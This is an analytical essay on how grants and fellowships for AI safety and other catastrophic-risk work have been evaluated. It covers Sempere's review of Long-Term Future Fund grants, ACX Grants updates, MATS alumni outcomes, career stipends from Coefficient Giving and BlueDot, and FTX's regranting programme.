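In June 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere published *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, a review of what the fund's first speculative grants had achieved. He was surprised that nobody had done one before. The review covers the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched briefly for each of them on Google, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers publish. He consulted few other people, because he wanted about 80% of the value of an evaluation for 20% of the work. He judged each grant by the purpose the fund had given for it, or by something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. He considered 23 grants and left out five others, worth $195,000, because he might seem to have a conflict of interest.

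| Outcome | Money | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | $178,500 (22%) | 6 (26%) |
| As expected | $147,250 (18%) | 5 (22%) |
| Worse than hoped | $80,000 (10%) | 3 (13%) |
| Unsuccessful | $110,000 (13%) | 3 (13%) |
| Very little information | $287,900 (36%) | 6 (26%) |
| All rated grants | $803,650 | 23 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, but they received only 41% of the money. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, without saying how he got that range. It would fit if he included the five grants he had left out, since 11 of 28 is 39% and those 11 received 33% of the money given to all 28. But that would count the five as failures, even though he never judged them.

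The six grants Sempere found very little about make a bigger difference. They averaged $48,000, against $30,000 for the others, so more than a third of the money went to projects whose results he couldn't see. If all six succeeded, successful projects made up 74% of the grants and received 76% of the money. Sempere at first took a lack of information as a sign of failure. But when he followed up on some grants, he found that a few people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. If his other verdicts are right, at least 48% of the grants succeeded.

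It is hard to say whether 48% is good. Sempere was at first disappointed by his own lower figure, but he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The fund could also have been too cautious, since Karnofsky was prepared to back projects with a 90% chance of failure. We can't judge this from the share of successes without some idea of how large they were. Sempere's top category would include both a project that went slightly better than expected and one that transformed its field.

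### Views and visits

Sempere published two of his assessments in full. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views when he applied. The nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000, for a total of about 963,000. If the fund had paid $39,000 in each of those years, each view would have cost about 8 cents (Sempere gives 7). He rated the grant more successful than expected.

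Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from Patreon supporters, and probably some advertising income. Sempere therefore wanted to reduce the fund's credit using the Shapley value, which credits each contributor with the average of what they add across every order in which the contributors could join. If Miles needed both the grant and his Patreon income to make the videos, each source gets half the credit, and the fund's cost per view doubles to 16 cents. Sempere thought even 30 cents would be cheap. But Miles was making videos before the grant, so he would probably have made some of the later ones without it.

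The value of a view depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change, which Sempere considered uncertain and difficult to measure. Three years later, a commenter on *Review of Past Grants* (2024), a critique of another of the fund's grants, said they knew of people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to Miles's videos. Each researcher would have cost the fund about $8,000 if one view in 100,000 led to such a decision, and about $80,000 if one in a million did. It is impossible to tell from view counts which rate is closer to the truth.

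The other published assessment concerns Kocherga, a meeting place in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism, which received $50,000. Sempere, who is not Russian, found the grant hard to judge, so he asked Kocherga's organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin. Matyuhin said that the grant had kept Kocherga open until 2020, when it became financially independent. It had since moved online and was holding 8 to 12 events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere judged the grant to have been as successful as expected, but wrote that the case for Kocherga's impact was much the same as it had been three years earlier.

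Technical papers found by a search still need a specialist to judge them. In EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the manager who recommended three $30,000 grants for independent AI safety research wrote that researchers at MIRI would assess the quality of the work. Their assessment is a better test than a search, although they had their own views about which approaches were promising.

### What would have happened without the grant

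The same round included $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard. The Long-Term Future Fund shared the cost of his project with another EA Funds programme, because only part of his research was about the long-term future. If the research succeeds, both funds can fairly claim credit, but a donor who adds up their successes will count it twice.

Two of the 23 grants that the managers recommended that April are rare examples of what happens when the fund doesn't pay. One was for the *Harry Potter* books, which a private donor paid for before CEA had made a decision. The other was $20,000 for work on preventing burnout, which CEA declined to fund, first on legal grounds and then because it was outside the fund's scope. A private donor paid for that too. Evidently neither project depended on the fund's money, although the donor who paid for the burnout project knew about it from the application.

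Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. Finding out would require following rejected applicants, but Sempere looked only at grantees. In the year to March 2023, the fund did not fund 615 applications, many of which its managers had scored. A researcher with access to those scores could compare applicants just above and just below the funding threshold, as economists have done with scientific grants.

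### Did experience help?

Sempere thought that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better than the rest, though he gave no figures. This suggested to him a model in which people first do the work for free, show they can do it, and later get paid. He noted that the model has tradeoffs but didn't name them.

Part of the pattern may come from his method. People who have already published work or built an audience are easier to find online, whereas he would probably put a first-time researcher who only shared notes privately under "very little information". Experienced people may also need the grant less, as Miles's income from Patreon suggests. A fund that expects people to work for free first will mostly get applications from those who can afford to.

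The finding is still useful, because a track record need not be long. The PhD student whose $30,000 grant Habryka supported was a beginner by most standards, but he had already designed a way to limit an AI system's side effects, and the fund could inspect that work. A funder can ask for such evidence without restricting grants to established researchers.

The finding also does little to weaken the case for cheap trials, which already assumes that most newcomers will disappoint. Sempere's review did not cover whether the strong newcomers later received more money. It also provides little evidence about career changers, because only one grant in the sample paid mainly for study, a $10,000 award to someone preparing for a PhD in machine learning. Habryka wrote that this was probably the grant he felt least confident about among those he recommended that April.

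### Too few grants to find a rare success

Sempere's sample of 23 grants is too small to show whether hits-based giving worked. If one grant in 50 is a great success, there is about a 63% chance (0.98^23) that a sample of 23 contains none. If the rate is one in 25, the chance is still 39%. At the one-in-50 rate, a reviewer would need about 150 grants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one great success. The ordinary success rate is also uncertain, because 11 successes out of 23 is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere between about 29% and 67%, even if every verdict is correct.

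The fund later made enough grants for a better test. If one in 50 grants is a great success, the 263 it made in the year to March 2023 should include about five, and the chance that they include none is about 0.5%. It might still be many years before a reviewer could recognise the successes.

By then, outsiders could see less, because grantees had been free to refuse a public report since *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021). There had been 52 refusals up to April 2023, and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues counted 13 more over the next 11 months in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (2024), from grantees who had received $529,819 in total. Another 25 grantees, who had received $790,251 in total, were listed without their names. Without names to search for, outsiders could not repeat Sempere's searches on these grants.

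Sempere also kept most of his results private. He wrote assessments of each grant and showed them to some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found them at least somewhat useful. He didn't publish them because a researcher who had produced nothing might already feel bad, and a public verdict could make other people treat them worse. His judgements were speculative, and a mistake could do the researcher a lot of harm. He thought most of those who failed had taken a reasonable risk.

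This was considerate, but outsiders can examine only two of the 23 cases, so they can't check whether he was too generous or too harsh overall. He recognised that publishing might help others understand the fund, and asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum what they thought. A reviewer could partly solve the problem by asking each grantee for permission, as Sempere did with Matyuhin, although people whose projects went well are presumably more likely to agree.

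### Asking the grantees

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, announced the first awards from his programme, ACX Grants, in late 2021. The projects ranged from deworming drugs to voting reform, and only some concerned existential risk. In the blog's *ACX Grants Project Updates* (2022), Alexander reported that recipients rated their own progress after about a year at an average of 6.5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 5 meant "about as well as expected".

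Thirty-three of the 40 projects he listed have a public score. Readers can compare these scores with Sempere's verdicts on the 17 grants he found enough information about.

| Result | Sempere's verdicts | ACX grantees on themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 (35%) | 24 (73%) |
| As expected | 5 (29%) | 4 (12%) |
| Worse than expected | 6 (35%) | 5 (15%) |

The projects differ too much for the gap to be a reliable measure of exaggeration. Alexander thought applicants might have been too modest about their chances when they applied, might be inflating their progress now, or might really have done better than expected. But some of the scores look generous. A team that found its plan for tutoring software probably wouldn't work gave itself a 5. Someone who had put his project aside for better-funded work, with Alexander's approval, gave himself a 6.

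Sempere was one of the recipients, and his search engine for forecasting questions scored 8. According to the project's update in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025), the site was still online but costly to maintain, and a rival was perhaps a better choice. Alexander's programme funded Sempere again that year, giving $50,000 for a team that watches for emerging disasters.

Alexander received no news from six of the first 24 projects in the 2025 update. Five of those grantees had scored themselves in 2022, with an average of 6.4, so the silent projects had not been doing noticeably worse than the others. Many grantees told Alexander that his request had gone to their spam folder. He had also lost track of some successes. One group he funded had been replicating newly published psychology studies for years and had finished 11 before he noticed.

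Even a complete answer can be hard to score. Alexander funded a campaign for a new voting system in Seattle. The city council responded by putting a different reform on the ballot, possibly to stop any change, and that reform unexpectedly won. Alexander wondered whether this counted as a success for his grant. Another group surveyed attitudes to human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. It published the paper it had promised, which Alexander assumed would help, but he was frustrated that he still couldn't measure the effect.

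The grants most relevant to existential risk had encouraging results. One helped a graduate student afford a long round of interviews for academic jobs, and he now leads AI safety research at a university. Another grantee, who wanted to start in AI safety research, was 90% sure that applying was the most pivotal thing he would ever do. He had an internship by the first update. An exploratory grant for policy work in Australia led indirectly to an organisation called Good Ancestors. Alexander called it one of the country's most influential AI safety organisations in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) and gave it another $65,000. These early grants seem to have led to years of further work, though the graduate student might well have become a professor anyway.

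Alexander suspected that the most important result of his first round was the funding his grantees received afterwards. The FTX Future Fund gave several of them much larger sums, and Open Philanthropy gave the developers of a deworming drug $1.6 million. Later funding is easy to count, but it directly shows only that another funder liked the project. It is especially weak evidence when that funder is looking for ways to spend billions of dollars, as the FTX Future Fund was. Several grantees also said that being mentioned on the blog had helped them as much as the money, so another funder might achieve less with the same grants.

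### The $100,000 video game

*Review of Past Grants* examines a $100,000 grant that the Long-Term Future Fund made to Lone Pine Games in July 2022. The money was for a video game about the stop-button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the reviewer could find no trace of the game. The company had released one earlier game, a city-building simulator, and had since stopped developing it. The reviewer claimed to have found many other cases, some worse, but named only this one because the recipient was a company.

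The manager who had assessed the application agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect. It was made when FTX money was at its peak and funders struggled to find good projects, and the manager probably wouldn't have made it in 2024. But the manager also thought that most early software projects end this way, and that $100,000 buys only two to five months of a competent engineer's time at market rates. A commenter replied that this excuses funding a game that influences no one, but that there shouldn't be much risk of the game never being made. If the fund often paid people to make things that never appeared, the commenter argued, it was probably choosing badly.

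The fund knew more than its critic because grantees sent it progress reports every six months, and one manager believed that this grantee had put in the hours it promised. The fund had not paid in instalments. The manager said that tying payments to agreed results could double the time it took to assess an application. He had commissioned reviews of past grants but was unhappy with them, and he hoped to find a better way to evaluate them.

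One bad grant out of more than 820 doesn't show how common bad grants were, especially when a critic picked it out. A random sample would, and it needn't be expensive. One commenter suggested spending 2% to 8% of the fund's budget on evaluation. On an average grant of $40,000, 2% is only $800, which might pay for a day or two of somebody's time. But 2% of the $9.1 million the fund gave in the year to March 2023 is $182,000, enough for a serious study of a sample of that year's grants. Another commenter proposed a cheaper method, in which grantees would receive a form listing their original aims and say how far they had met them, and someone would check a few answers at random.

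### Evaluating the fund instead of its grants

Giving What We Can mostly looked at how the fund made decisions. According to *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), its researchers spent about ten working days on each organisation they reviewed, much of it on planning and correspondence. This was enough time to notice slow replies and thin reasoning, but not to trace what hundreds of grantees had done.

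In the companion report, *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) wrote that it is hard to judge a fund by its grants' outcomes because experts on catastrophic risk often disagree about whether a grant did good or harm, and the field has no widely agreed measures of success. He thought Longview Philanthropy had the better processes. It made fewer and larger grants, usually to bigger organisations, and could spend more time on each. The Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to support projects that nobody else would have paid for. He found no good reason to prefer either fund for an extra dollar, so Giving What We Can recommended both. Giving What We Can had a conflict of interest, because it had started the Longview fund in 2022 and managed its communications until partway through the evaluation.

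Townsend could compare one older grant's results with expectations because Longview had made specific forecasts of what the grantee would achieve. Public information showed that the grantee had done at least as well as forecast. Longview checked its forecasts only when it renewed a grant. Similar forecasts would have helped Sempere, who had to work out what counted as "expected" from the managers' published reasons. A manager could write "60% chance of a finished paper within 18 months" in about a minute, and after 100 grants the fund would know how well its managers predict such things.

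Longview is also closing the fund that Giving What We Can recommended in 2023, so neither of that year's two recommended funds will build up such a record. In 2026 Giving What We Can approached eight grantmakers and evaluators that work on catastrophic risks. Only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready for an evaluation, and the results are due by December.

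## Paying for a career change: individual stipends and mentored fellowships

Now that the Long-Term Future Fund is closed, a newcomer who needs several months' living costs can apply to Coefficient Giving or to BlueDot Impact, a British charity that runs courses on AI safety and biosecurity. Both pay people directly and mostly leave them to find their own supervision. Fellowships such as MATS instead provide a stipend, a mentor and a group of peers for about three months.

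### Coefficient Giving's career grants

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes a programme for people in any country and at any career stage who want to reduce global catastrophic risks or improve the long-term future. The programme pays for degrees, unpaid internships, professional certificates, independent study and time to explore. Possible applicants range from an undergraduate who hopes to do a PhD in machine learning to a professor who wants a year's sabbatical to look for ways to contribute to AI safety. A computational biologist could apply for four months of funding to learn how companies screen orders for dangerous DNA.

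Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a half-page budget, a two-page CV and their academic transcripts. Some also have a short video interview. The funder aims to review proposals within six weeks, and sometimes faster for people with a deadline. It has no quota and intends to fund everyone above its threshold. It accepts that plans may fail, but wants evidence that applicants have thought in some detail about how their new career would reduce risk. The short form saves applicants time, but it leaves the funder relying heavily on the CV and transcripts, which favour people with conventional credentials.

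Open Philanthropy's *Support for Career Development and Transitions* lists a programme total of $6,725,013 for 2022 to 2024. That is about $2.2 million a year, or a quarter of what the Long-Term Future Fund gave to all projects in the year to March 2023.

### When an applicant has other offers

Coefficient Giving wants to support people only where its money would make a difference. Applicants meet this condition if they can't find enough money elsewhere, or if the money they have found comes with serious restrictions, such as teaching duties or limits on their research. The funder may turn down promising people who already have equivalent support. Recipients must report any other income, and the funder may then change the size or length of the grant.

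Funders can test counterfactual impact by estimating how likely each applicant is to find the money elsewhere. If a university will pay for a student's PhD on the topic they would have chosen anyway, a grant mostly saves the university money. But strong applicants tend to have more offers, so the test can favour weaker ones. Suppose a strong applicant's work is worth 10 units, and they have a 70% chance of finding the money elsewhere. A weaker applicant's work is worth 4 units, and their chance is 10%. Funding the strong applicant adds 3 units on average, while funding the weaker one adds 3.6. But if the strong applicant's chance is really 60%, funding them adds 4 units and is the better choice.

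No funder can estimate an applicant's other prospects that precisely. Applicants have a reason to say they would give up without the grant, and even honest ones may not know what they would do. The funder can ask about other offers and, later, about income, but it can't observe what the recipient would have done without its money. The test can also penalise initiative, because someone who spends weeks finding a scholarship may lose the grant, while someone who applies to Coefficient Giving first may keep it.

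Even successful recipients often say that the grant sped up their move. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a start-up before Coefficient Giving supported him, estimates that his move into AI safety would otherwise have taken several months longer. Cecil Abungu, who received a grant for a PhD on law and AI, thinks he would probably have had to do other work to pay for the PhD without it. Both estimates sound realistic, and they imply a much smaller effect than if the grant had made the career possible, although a few months may matter a lot to a funder that expects AI to transform the world soon.

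MATS, a fellowship that Coefficient Giving helps to fund, asked its summer 2023 fellows what they might have done without the programme. Half chose independent research, 46% chose studying on their own and 41% chose working at a technology company; they could choose more than one answer. In a later survey, 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend, though the programme itself may still have changed what they did.

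### BlueDot's rapid and career transition grants

By late 2026 BlueDot had made 1,359 rapid grants totalling $4.3 million and 84 career transition grants totalling $5.3 million, according to BlueDot Impact's *Grants*. The rapid grants averaged about $3,200 and the career transition grants about $63,000. BlueDot also makes seed grants to new organisations.

| | Coefficient Giving's career grants | BlueDot's rapid grants | BlueDot's career transition grants |
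|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Depends on the applicant's budget | Up to $20,000 | $20,000 to $200,000 |
| Time to a decision | Six-week target | About 5 days | About 2 weeks |
| Typical use | Degrees, internships, study | Projects, events, computing, living costs | Full-time move into the field |
| Reporting | Other income, changes of enrolment | A short final report | Weekly updates, regular check-ins, a final report |
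| Where applicants can live | Any country | Excludes 23 countries, including China and India | Excludes the same 23 countries |

BlueDot Impact's rapid grants were once much smaller. *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects* limited applications to people taking or teaching one of its courses, and the money typically didn't pay for their own time. The first 77 grants came to just over $50,000, or about $650 each, and most paid for the computing costs of small research projects. BlueDot Impact then raised the limit to $10,000, because some of the grants it valued most had paid for things other than computing. The limit is now $20,000, and the money can cover living costs.

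The application takes about 15 minutes. A short process makes sense for grants this small, since Habryka once estimated that administering a grant costs $2,000, which would be almost two-thirds of the average rapid grant. BlueDot Impact tells applicants in *Rapid Grants* that they have a better chance if they have taken or taught one of its courses, or are active in the field. Judging people this way takes little effort, but it has the same drawback as the Long-Term Future Fund's reliance on personal networks, though people can apply to take a course.

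Career transition grants demand more of recipients, who must work full-time on the transition, with no side job, and return any unspent money if they find a full-time post. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* asks for recent work in the field or strong evidence from elsewhere. It generally rules out degrees, because BlueDot thinks most people have more direct routes. While designing the programme, then called *The Bridge*, BlueDot wanted people with "a strong track record" who were ready to leave their careers, so many recipients will be new to the field but experienced in other work.

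BlueDot also has a less strict counterfactual test than Coefficient Giving. Applicants only have to show that the money would improve the move's timing, focus, ambition, quality or chance of happening, not that the move would be impossible without the grant. This makes it easier to support strong applicants who have other options, but almost anyone can claim that money would help them start sooner or aim higher.

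The value of a grant depends heavily on whether it only brings a career forward or might also create one. If a $63,000 grant brings a career forward by six months, each extra month of work costs $10,500. If it also has a one-in-ten chance of producing a five-year career that would not otherwise have happened, it adds another six months on average, and the cost per month falls to $5,250. Neither BlueDot nor the recipient can know that chance from a single case.

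In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would review applications to its own programme jointly with BlueDot for several weeks, while keeping the final decision. Joint review saves time and lets them share what they know about applicants. But it also makes their judgements less independent, and a newcomer whom both misjudge in the same way loses two of the main sources of money at once. The two were not fully independent before the joint review either. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Coefficient Giving, lists a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot that Coefficient Giving recommended.

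### Four successful recipients

Coefficient Giving describes four people its career programme supported. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft to take a master's degree in machine learning, and has spent the past two years testing models at the UK's AI Security Institute. Robi Rahman spent four months on part-time study and internships while finishing a master's at Harvard, and later worked at two AI research organisations. Abungu moved from constitutional law to AI governance with one grant and began his PhD with a second. Cai planned to work through introductory AI safety projects, but instead accepted an internship at a biosecurity organisation and now works there full-time.

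Cai's case is a good argument for letting recipients change their plans. But the four successes are almost no evidence of how often the grants work, because the funder chose them after seeing how they turned out. A programme that had made 100 grants could present four such successes even if the other 96 had achieved nothing.

The stories also cannot show how much the grants contributed. Before applying, these recipients already had Microsoft, Harvard or a start-up with well-known backers on their CVs, so some might have made the move on their savings. Souly took a BlueDot course, received the grant, and then worked at a university research centre before joining the institute. Each of these organisations could fairly list her as a success, so adding up their lists would count her several times.

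The funder could publish the share of a year's recipients who work in the field three years later, and the same figure for the applicants it narrowly rejected, without naming anyone.

### What a fellowship adds to a stipend

MATS matches newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. Its ten-week programme in autumn 2026 offered fellows a stipend of $5,000 a month, a computing budget of $8,000 a month, housing, meals and travel. While raising money for 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS estimated that each additional fellow would cost $40,800. That would pay someone working alone the same monthly stipend for about eight months.

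The choice is therefore between a few months with a mentor and most of a year without one. In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes, 72% of respondents called mentorship the most valuable part or a significant part of what they gained, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. Mentors with little time or experience were less useful. Good mentors are also scarce, and they usually give up research time to work with fellows, so the full cost to the field may be well above $40,800.

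Mentors also help choose the fellows. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, according to an unsigned analysis of its selection process (2026). A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and graded the rest on research, technical and other skills. About 600 then applied to particular mentors or teams, who ranked them. MATS made roughly 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants, and put another 63 people on a waiting list. Mentors have a strong reason to choose carefully, because they will spend the next few months working with their fellows.

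Applications gave only a rough idea of who would do well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares application information from three earlier cohorts with the ratings mentors gave during the programme. The application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings across the three cohorts. A coding test helped predict who got in but not how mentors later rated them.

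These samples contained only 55 to 67 people, all of whom MATS had already admitted. The same information may separate fellows from rejected applicants much better. Still, if MATS can't rank its best applicants accurately with tests and expert reviewers, Coefficient Giving is unlikely to do it from two 250-word statements and a CV. Funders would probably do better to screen out clearly unsuitable people and then learn from short grants than to spend many more hours ranking the rest.

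### What MATS alumni report

Of the 72 alumni who answered the 2024 survey, 49% were working or interning on AI safety and 29% were researching it independently. But only 46% of alumni replied, so the share of all alumni in the field could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were in it, to 90%, if all of them were.

About 54% of respondents had got past the first round of interviews for a job, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Since joining, 68% had published research on AI safety, most commonly as posts on LessWrong. 78% said their publications "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, but this result is hard to interpret because "possibly" is a weak claim.

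In 2025 MATS surveyed alumni again and received 123 replies. The selection analysis breaks down 106 of them by cohort. Of these, 64% had published something since the programme and 33% had a paper at a leading conference. The figures were much higher for older cohorts. In the fourth and fifth cohorts, 85% of alumni had published, compared with 36% in the eighth. The older group had had more time to publish, but alumni whose careers went badly may also have stopped answering surveys.

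The employment figures from 2025 look unreliable. In one cohort, 94% of respondents supposedly worked at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, which makes sense only if nearly all were counted in both categories. According to the analysis, the survey should be read as an upper bound.

Thirty-two alumni said MATS had improved their skills, more than mentioned any other benefit. But alumni mentioned a stronger CV, professional contacts and references from mentors 75 times in total. These three benefits help a person get a job, which helps the field only if that person is better than whoever would otherwise have been hired, or if the job would otherwise have stayed empty.

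### How much selection could explain

By MATS's own count, about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. But the programme accepts only one applicant in 18, so its alumni should be impressive even if it teaches them nothing. If 96 of 120 fellows (80%) end up in the field at a total cost of $4.9 million, the cost per person the programme brought into the field depends on how many of them would have got there anyway.

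| Share of fellows who would have entered the field anyway | People the programme adds | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | $51,000 |
| 20% | 72 | $68,000 |
| 40% | 48 | $102,000 |
| 60% | 24 | $204,000 |

If 80% of fellows would have entered the field anyway, the programme adds nobody to it, though it might still make the fellows better researchers or get them working sooner. Half of the 2023 fellows thought they might otherwise have spent the summer on independent research, so the lower rows of the table are realistic.

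Christopher Clay looked up more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that about 80% were working in AI safety, roughly the same as at MATS. The fellowships may all be equally good, or people who get into any of them may already be determined to work in the field. Clay produced the figure quickly, partly with AI tools and his own judgement about what counted, and described it as a rough indication.

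MATS could make a better comparison by following its 63 waitlisted applicants, much as economists have done with people who narrowly missed a postdoctoral fellowship. If 70% of those who never got a place were working in AI safety two years later, the programme would be adding far less than its alumni figures suggest.

After the summer 2023 programme, someone from MATS thought it plausible that between one and five fellows accounted for most of its impact. A comparison of averages would miss this part of the case for MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded and runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has said that it almost certainly would not exist without MATS. If he is right, that one result could justify many fellowships that changed little. But this is his judgement about his own history, and a single organisation has no comparison group.

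### A return of 5,500 times

Coefficient Giving also pays organisations to help people change careers. Its first open call for these organisations closed in April 2026 and drew 474 applications (Coefficient Giving, *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP*, 2026). Staff or partner teams closely reviewed 111 of them, and Coefficient Giving awarded $13,075,301 to 28, an average of $467,000. Its other funds expected to support up to 16 more.

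Coefficient Giving had put the chance of receiving more than 40 applications to its *RFP on Effective Careers* at 25%, and had planned to spend about $5 million. Many of the strongest proposals came from organisations well outside effective altruism, including several it hadn't known about. This is good evidence for open calls, because a large and well-connected funder had badly underestimated how many worthwhile applicants existed beyond its network. The call was also fairly open to new groups, since it asked applicants for a track record only if they had one. Coefficient Giving is now considering separate small grants for organisations that are just starting.

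It estimates that each dollar of these grants will produce about $5,500 of social benefit, in a unit that Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The model assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so $1 for someone who earns $500 a year counts as 100 units. A year of healthy life counts as 100,000. A return of 5,500 times is therefore like buying a year of healthy life for about $18, compared with $50 at the funder's minimum return of 2,000 times.

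The funder has to estimate how many people will change careers, how many would have done so anyway, and how much good the others will do in their new jobs to calculate such a return. It announced the result without these inputs, but we can estimate them roughly by working backwards. If a programme spends $10,000 on each person who changes career, a return of 5,500 times requires each change to do as much good as 550 years of healthy life. Someone who improves a health ministry's budget could easily achieve that, but it is a lot to expect from the average person who takes career advice.

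Coefficient Giving says the estimates are early and uncertain. They cover about 85% of the grants, and applicants varied widely in how they tracked their own results. In its 2026 strategy, *Going Bigger*, the funder listed the value of different career shifts among its unsettled questions, although the estimates depend on it. When the funder was still called Open Philanthropy, staff also warned that their models were more likely to overestimate grants that work through other people's donations or efforts, because the models can leave out what those people contribute.

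The grants' average return would still exceed the funder's minimum if the funder had overestimated returns by a factor of 2.7. Some individual grants might fall below the minimum, since a few very high estimates can raise an average. We can also learn little about existential risk from this result, because 13 of the 28 grants support careers across all the funder's causes, and global health is the most common focus among the other 15.

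### Living from grant to grant

If the next funder takes six weeks to decide, someone on a six-month grant has to apply again after four and a half months to avoid a gap in funding, often before the first project is finished. On a four-month grant, they have to apply after about eleven weeks. BlueDot makes this easier by deciding in two weeks, but that doesn't help applicants it rejects.

One MATS alum wrote in the 2024 survey that they had applied for AI safety jobs for years and now found short grants too stressful. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the people they had met through MATS made an enormous difference. Two comments aren't enough to establish how common these problems are, but 29% of respondents were working independently, and 46% of respondents wanted more connections to possible collaborators.

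Finishing a fellowship can make the need for money more pressing. MATS found that during its winter 2023–24 programme, a lack of mentors and collaborators became less of an obstacle for fellows, while a lack of funding became more of one. At the end, more than 60% of fellows also considered their publication record an obstacle. This makes sense because fellows finish with a better idea of what to work on but lose their stipend, and a paper started during the programme may not come out for many months.

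Short grants let the funder stop early if the work goes badly, but they leave recipients with months of uncertainty that longer grants would reduce. BlueDot's system could ease this trade-off, because someone there sees weekly updates and talks to the recipient regularly. With that information, a funder could decide on a renewal two months before the money ran out, which would give a recipient who was going to lose it time to look for a job. These check-ins don't replace research supervision, because a BlueDot contact can notice that a plan has stalled but may not be able to tell whether a proof is wrong or an experiment is worth running.

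These grants also come without the protections of a job. BlueDot tells recipients that it is not their employer and that they must handle their own taxes. This may be a minor nuisance for a graduate with savings and no dependants, but it is a much bigger concern for someone with children or a mortgage. Short grants may therefore put off some of the experienced people BlueDot wants to attract.

### Are there enough jobs?

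The 80% of alumni said to work in AI safety include independent researchers as well as people with jobs. Independent researchers made up 37% of the 2024 respondents who were in the field, and many of them presumably needed another grant. Clay found that 11% of the alumni he studied had gone on to a second fellowship, which struck him as inefficient. A commenter replied that some people may need six months of support instead of three.

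*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who care enough about having a direct impact can rationally attempt a career change that will probably fail. Someone who would lose $50,000 in earnings by trying, and who values success at $1 million, should try if the chance of success is above 5%. But individually sensible choices may produce too many or too few failed attempts for the field. The essay also notes that a career change adds less than it seems to when many good people compete for the same role.

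Stipends make this problem harder. If a funder covers the $50,000, the applicant will think almost any chance of success is worth taking, while donors pay for the failures. The cost used to deter people with poor odds, so the funder now has to screen them out. It also has to know whether posts are going unfilled, because another qualified candidate is worth far more in a specialty where employers can't hire than in one where each vacancy already has ten strong applicants.

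Kidd has acknowledged that the programmes and the job market are highly selective. He thinks the field is small because it lacks strong founders, people to build institutions, and grantmakers. If he is right, paying more people to train will mostly increase competition for jobs unless some of them start organisations. MATS has had over 500 fellows, and its alumni have helped to found more than 30 organisations and research teams. If each employed five people, that would be 150 jobs, though some of the founders would have started something anyway.

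Coefficient Giving's careers team hopes that within three to five years its grantees will produce about 1,000 career changes a year across all its causes. It isn't sure whether the limit will be talent, founders or the amount of money organisations can absorb.

Most people who apply to a programme like MATS will not get in, and many try repeatedly. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Kidd thought it would be deeply unfortunate if rejected applicants gave up on AI safety altogether. He liked the idea of giving them tailored advice but said it would be really expensive, and he also suggested publishing application statistics. Publishing them would cost very little and would let people see the odds before they left a job.

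## Letting individuals make the grants: regranting, speculation grants and Lightcone Commons

In regranting, a funder gives a chosen person, called a regrantor, a budget to make grants on their own judgement, and usually checks little beyond whether each grant is legal and safe. This makes use of what regrantors already know about applicants. A researcher who has worked beside an applicant for six months, for example, knows most of what a committee would have to find out through interviews and reference checks.

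Letting individuals make grants can save a lot of staff time, because central review of small grants takes many hours. According to *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, CEA gave away £500,000 in one round. Its staff had worked about 740 hours on the round and expected to work another 100, so they distributed about £600 an hour. They estimated that Open Philanthropy distributed £20,000 an hour. At CEA's rate, giving away £10 million would take about ten people a year. CEA warned that the comparison had limitations. For example, it counts only money, and an hour spent finding an excellent £10,000 grant may be worth more than an hour spent approving £20,000 for a well-known charity.

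Regranting still takes hours of work, but the regrantor has already done it, usually while doing something else. They know only the people they happen to have met.

### The Future Fund and Manifund

The FTX Future Fund tried regranting on a large scale in 2022, under Nick Beckstead, who had been the Long-Term Future Fund's first manager. In an update that June, it reported more than 100 regrantors, typically with budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars. Within a few months they had made about 170 grants and investments worth roughly $31 million, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund took a year to give away $9.1 million.

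When FTX collapsed that November, the Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Recipients who had planned around the money all had to look for other funding at the same time. Those who had already been paid didn't know whether the bankrupt company's creditors would want the money back. The regrantors' budgets all came from one source, so the programme failed regardless of their judgement. It ended before most of the projects could have produced anything, so the field's largest trial of regranting showed that it was fast but provided very little evidence about whether the grants were good.

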